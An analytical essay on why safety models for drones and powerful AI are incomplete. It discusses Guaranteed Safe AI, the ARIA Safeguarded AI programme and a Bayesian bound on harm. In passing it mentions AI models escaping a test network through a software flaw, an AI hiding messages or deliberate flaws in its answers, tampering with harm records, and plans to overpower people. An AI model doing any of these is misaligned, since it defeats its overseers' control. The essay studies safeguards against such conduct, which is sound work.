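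| Route | Collisions | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the paddock | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Around the paddock | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A model that covers only collisions ranks the first route as better, while the fuller model ranks the second as better. If the second route also followed a bridle path and caused five falls, the totals would be 6 for the first route and 7 for the second, and the collision-only model would rank them correctly despite leaving out falls.

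A safety check compares each action with a limit, so ranking the actions correctly is not enough. With a limit of three harms per 10,000 flights, a check using the collision model would allow both of those routes, while one using the fuller model would block both. A simplification that works for choosing between routes can therefore be useless for deciding whether to fly at all.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, examine when a limited picture is adequate for a decision made by someone whose awareness grows over time. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that the calculation has any special authority. He argues that people construct small worlds, and that the calculation is an argument by analogy, which may be good or bad, comparing their decision with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. On this view, a flight simulator's result is only as convincing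 as the comparison between the simulated flight and the real one.

### The regress argument

These ideas suggest a general argument against relying on any safety model, though none of the writers discussed here states it in the form below.

1. Engineers are justified in leaving something out of a safety model only if they have good reason to believe that the omission will not let a harmful action through.
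2. That reason has to come from knowledge about the thing left out and its connections with the machine.
3. The safety model contains no such knowledge, because the thing is outside its boundary.
4. A wider model that does contain it has a boundary of its own.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that we cannot use any safety model to justify its own boundary. With premise 4, they also imply that widening the model only leaves the same problem at the new boundary.

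Premise 1 requires only good reason. Requiring certainty would rule out every bridge and aircraft too. Four replies address the other premises or what seems to follow from them.

Engineers can accept all four premises and justify the model by wider analysis at design time. A team might spend a month analyzing hazards and tracing dependencies, then give the drone a small model that runs in milliseconds. This is ordinary engineering practice, and it stops the regress at whatever the team knows. That may be a very good place to stop for a warehouse robot with years of incident reports, but a team working on a new machine in a new setting has much less to go on.

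The **physical isolation** reply challenges premise 2. If a test network has no connection to the internet, engineers need to understand only the barrier, not the companies beyond it, and they can test the barrier by trying to get through. Such tests can miss things, as when OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw, but checking one barrier is far easier than listing everyone beyond it. This defence doesn't work for a delivery drone, which has to go where people live.

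**Cautious over-approximation.** A model can allow for outside influences without describing them, as when an engineer assumes the worst possible wind within set limits. This partly answers premise 3 for unmodelled causes, once somebody has set those limits. It helps much less with unmodelled effects. To be cautious about unknown effects, the check would have to treat every outside change as harm, including the delivery of a parcel.

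Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes a limit on an AI's influence that doesn't require a list of consequences. If a verifier proves that the AI's solution to a problem is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. The AI cannot hide a message or a deliberate flaw by choosing among acceptable answers. If there were 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice could carry ten bits.

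This is a counterexample to premise 2 when the concern is that an AI might secretly steer the result. But it limits the AI's influence over the answer, not the consequences of using the answer. If there is only one shortest route to a customer and it crosses the paddock, an AI with a single bit of influence can still send the drone over the horse.

A model's own calculations can't show that its boundary is in the right place, but it may be. A model of a water tank may include everything that could make the tank overflow, and an engineer who has inspected the pipes can have very good reason to believe that it does.

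### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who made the most developed proposal for safety checks on powerful AI, accept that models will be incomplete. Their proposal combines a world model that predicts what an AI system's outputs would do, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the risk that it doesn't.

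The world model can be vague about many of the effects it has to cover. It can describe a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. Engineers can also use several models at once and weaken the guarantee to reflect their uncertainty about which is right. In one self-driving example, monitors check the model's assumptions during the journey and, if any fail, hand control to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

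A short formula shows how doubt about the model carries over into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second, an hour's operation has 3,600 steps, and keeping this figure at 99% requires an ε of about 0.0000028. The engineer has to estimate ε, and the estimate must include the chance that the model lacks something nobody thought of, which is the regress argument in numerical form.

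Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. One of the highest levels uses models that engineers have proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. They add that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that the laws alone don't supply. The highest level uses no world model, and the specification has to hold in every possible world. That would remove the boundary, but such a specification could hardly include the condition that no rider falls, since any given flight would frighten a horse in some possible world.

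They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. The argument is fair for an AI that plans to overpower people, because such a plan requires predicting how people would resist, but it is weaker for side effects. A drone can deliver parcels reliably for years without anyone modelling its effect on horses. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction between information sufficient for a task and information sufficient for safety.

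They also answer that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But it does so only for the assumptions its builders know they are making, since an omission that nobody noticed is not written down anywhere.

#### The critics and the reply

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool ruled out certain bug-related failures but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

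Dickson's example of a chatbot that spreads misinformation is more troubling for the proposal. A user might post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. The developer can't tell in advance which parts of the world, or whose minds, the model should include, and more computing power would not solve that problem.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would seem to require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. A commenter objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested something narrower, a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier to prove, but such a machine could still make a dangerous pathogen that nobody had listed.

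Ammann replies that a model needs to be sound, but not exact. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, a check could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

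The virus check is a good example of what caution can achieve once somebody has specified which harm to prevent. But it would pass a virus that cannot enter human cells even if that virus could destroy a wheat crop.

Ammann accepts that the approach suits some problems much better than others. It works best where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow out of control, as in managing supply chains or electrical grids. Ammann considers it unpromising for chatbots, and less suitable wherever the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Ammann therefore concedes Dickson's misinformation example, and probably the rider in the paddock.

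In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to co-author the original proposal, dismissed the idea that useful sound approximations are feasible and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology. The reply offers no method, although it cites AI systems that could exploit human psychology as one reason for the approach.

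Hatfield-Dodds also said that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless if its guarantee were believable. That seems wrong for a guarantee that holds only while the model is right, as ModelPlex's does.

#### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it from its start in 2024, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

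In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the team into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs.

Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has given £22 million to eight projects that use AI to help prove software and hardware secure, and it dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical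 supply chains, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and not to any failure of world models, so the change is little evidence for the critics. It does postpone the hardest test. Software suits formal proof unusually well because engineers can give the verifier the complete program, whereas nobody can give it a complete description of a paddock.

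The model's boundary also matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme is therefore developing ways for AI to point out hidden assumptions and edge cases. Even without proving anything, an AI reviewer would be useful if it asked whether anyone rides near the route.

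### A bound on harm when the true model is unknown

Engineers can also consider many models at once and plan for the worst plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on the probability of harm that holds even when no one knows which model is true.

They compare the method to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk, the true risk cannot be higher. The committee can also ignore members whose theories the evidence has made very implausible.

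Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule updates this to a posterior, which rises if the theory predicted the data better than its rivals. The check ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk predicted by any of the theories it keeps.

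The proof has to show that the check is unlikely to discard the true theory:

1. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. New data multiply W by the probability that the whole mixture of theories gave those data, divided by the probability that the true theory gave them.
2. If the true theory generates the data, this factor averages at most 1. W therefore doesn't grow on average.
3. A positive quantity of this kind has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit.
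4. So with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.
5. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, the check keeps the true theory throughout, and the highest remaining estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.0005. The data don't have to be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it observes. If they are independent, the posterior also eventually settles on the true theory.

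The researchers tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. With a very small α, the check blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With an α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. With intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler check that averaged over the theories. All 1,024 possible lists were among the theories from the start, so the experiment did not test what happens when the correct list is missing.

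#### Two theories and a missing third

The bound requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. Suppose that a drone's operator has two theories about flights over the paddock, each with a prior of 50%. The drone's camera can record whether the horse moves, but the drone has left before any rider falls. (All the figures are invented.)

| Theory | Horse visibly moves | Rider falls |
|---|---|---|
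| A: the noise hardly matters | On 10% of flights | 1 flight in 10,000 |
| B: the noise frightens horses | On 50% of flights | 1 flight in 100 |
| Truth: a frightened horse usually freezes, then bolts | On 10% of flights | 1 flight in 50 |

With α at 0.001, the bound would hold with a probability of about 99.8% if A or B were true. Instead, this happens:

| Flights | Times the horse moved | Posterior of B | Bound on the risk | True risk |
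|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.06% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |

The bound is too low from the start, and more data make it worse. After 20 flights, the check discards the more cautious theory because it predicted the horse's movements badly. The remaining theory predicts those movements perfectly but underestimates the risk by a factor of 200.

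Adding the true theory with a prior of only 1% would fix this. It predicts the same camera data as theory A, so the data can't lower its probability relative to A's. After 20 flights its posterior would be about 2%, and the check would use the true theory's estimate of 1 in 50. The guarantee would be weaker, holding with a probability of about 90%, but the bound would be correct. The hard part is that somebody has to think of the possibility that a horse freezes before the theory can be added.

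If an operator tried to include every imaginable theory, one of them would be that each flight kills a rider unseen. The camera data could not make this theory less likely relative to A either, and if its prior were high enough for the check to keep it, the check would block every flight. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate actions that are not harmful. They also note that exact calculations with large sets of theories are impractical, and propose training neural networks to approximate the calculations.

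The bound also depends on what "harm" means in each theory. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether they predict when harm occurs or when somebody records it. The data support both equally until a harm goes unrecorded, and then they favour the theory about records. Counting interference with the records as a harm could deter an AI from tampering with them. But in the paddock, the drone's records never covered riders, even though nobody tampered with them.

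Worden raises a similar question about Scientist AI, Bengio's later proposal for a system that explains the world without acting in it and judges the actions of other AI systems. Bengio does not specify what Scientist AI's world model should include, but Worden believes it is meant to include the human social world.

#### Loosening the assumption

When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on whichever theories come closest to the truth in predicting the data. In the paddock, it therefore settles on theory A, the less accurate of the two about falls.

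Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. For example, someone who knows that a loud noise can make a horse bolt can foresee a possible fall without predicting the wind, the traffic or what the camera will record.

Imprecise probability, which Ammann's reply recommends for world models, is another way to loosen the assumption. A theory can give a range instead of a single figure, and the truth then only has to lie within that range. An operator who knew little about horses could put the risk of a fall between 0 and 1 in 10, and a cautious check would use 1 in 10. That would cover the frozen horse even if nobody had thought of it, as long as the operator had included riders.
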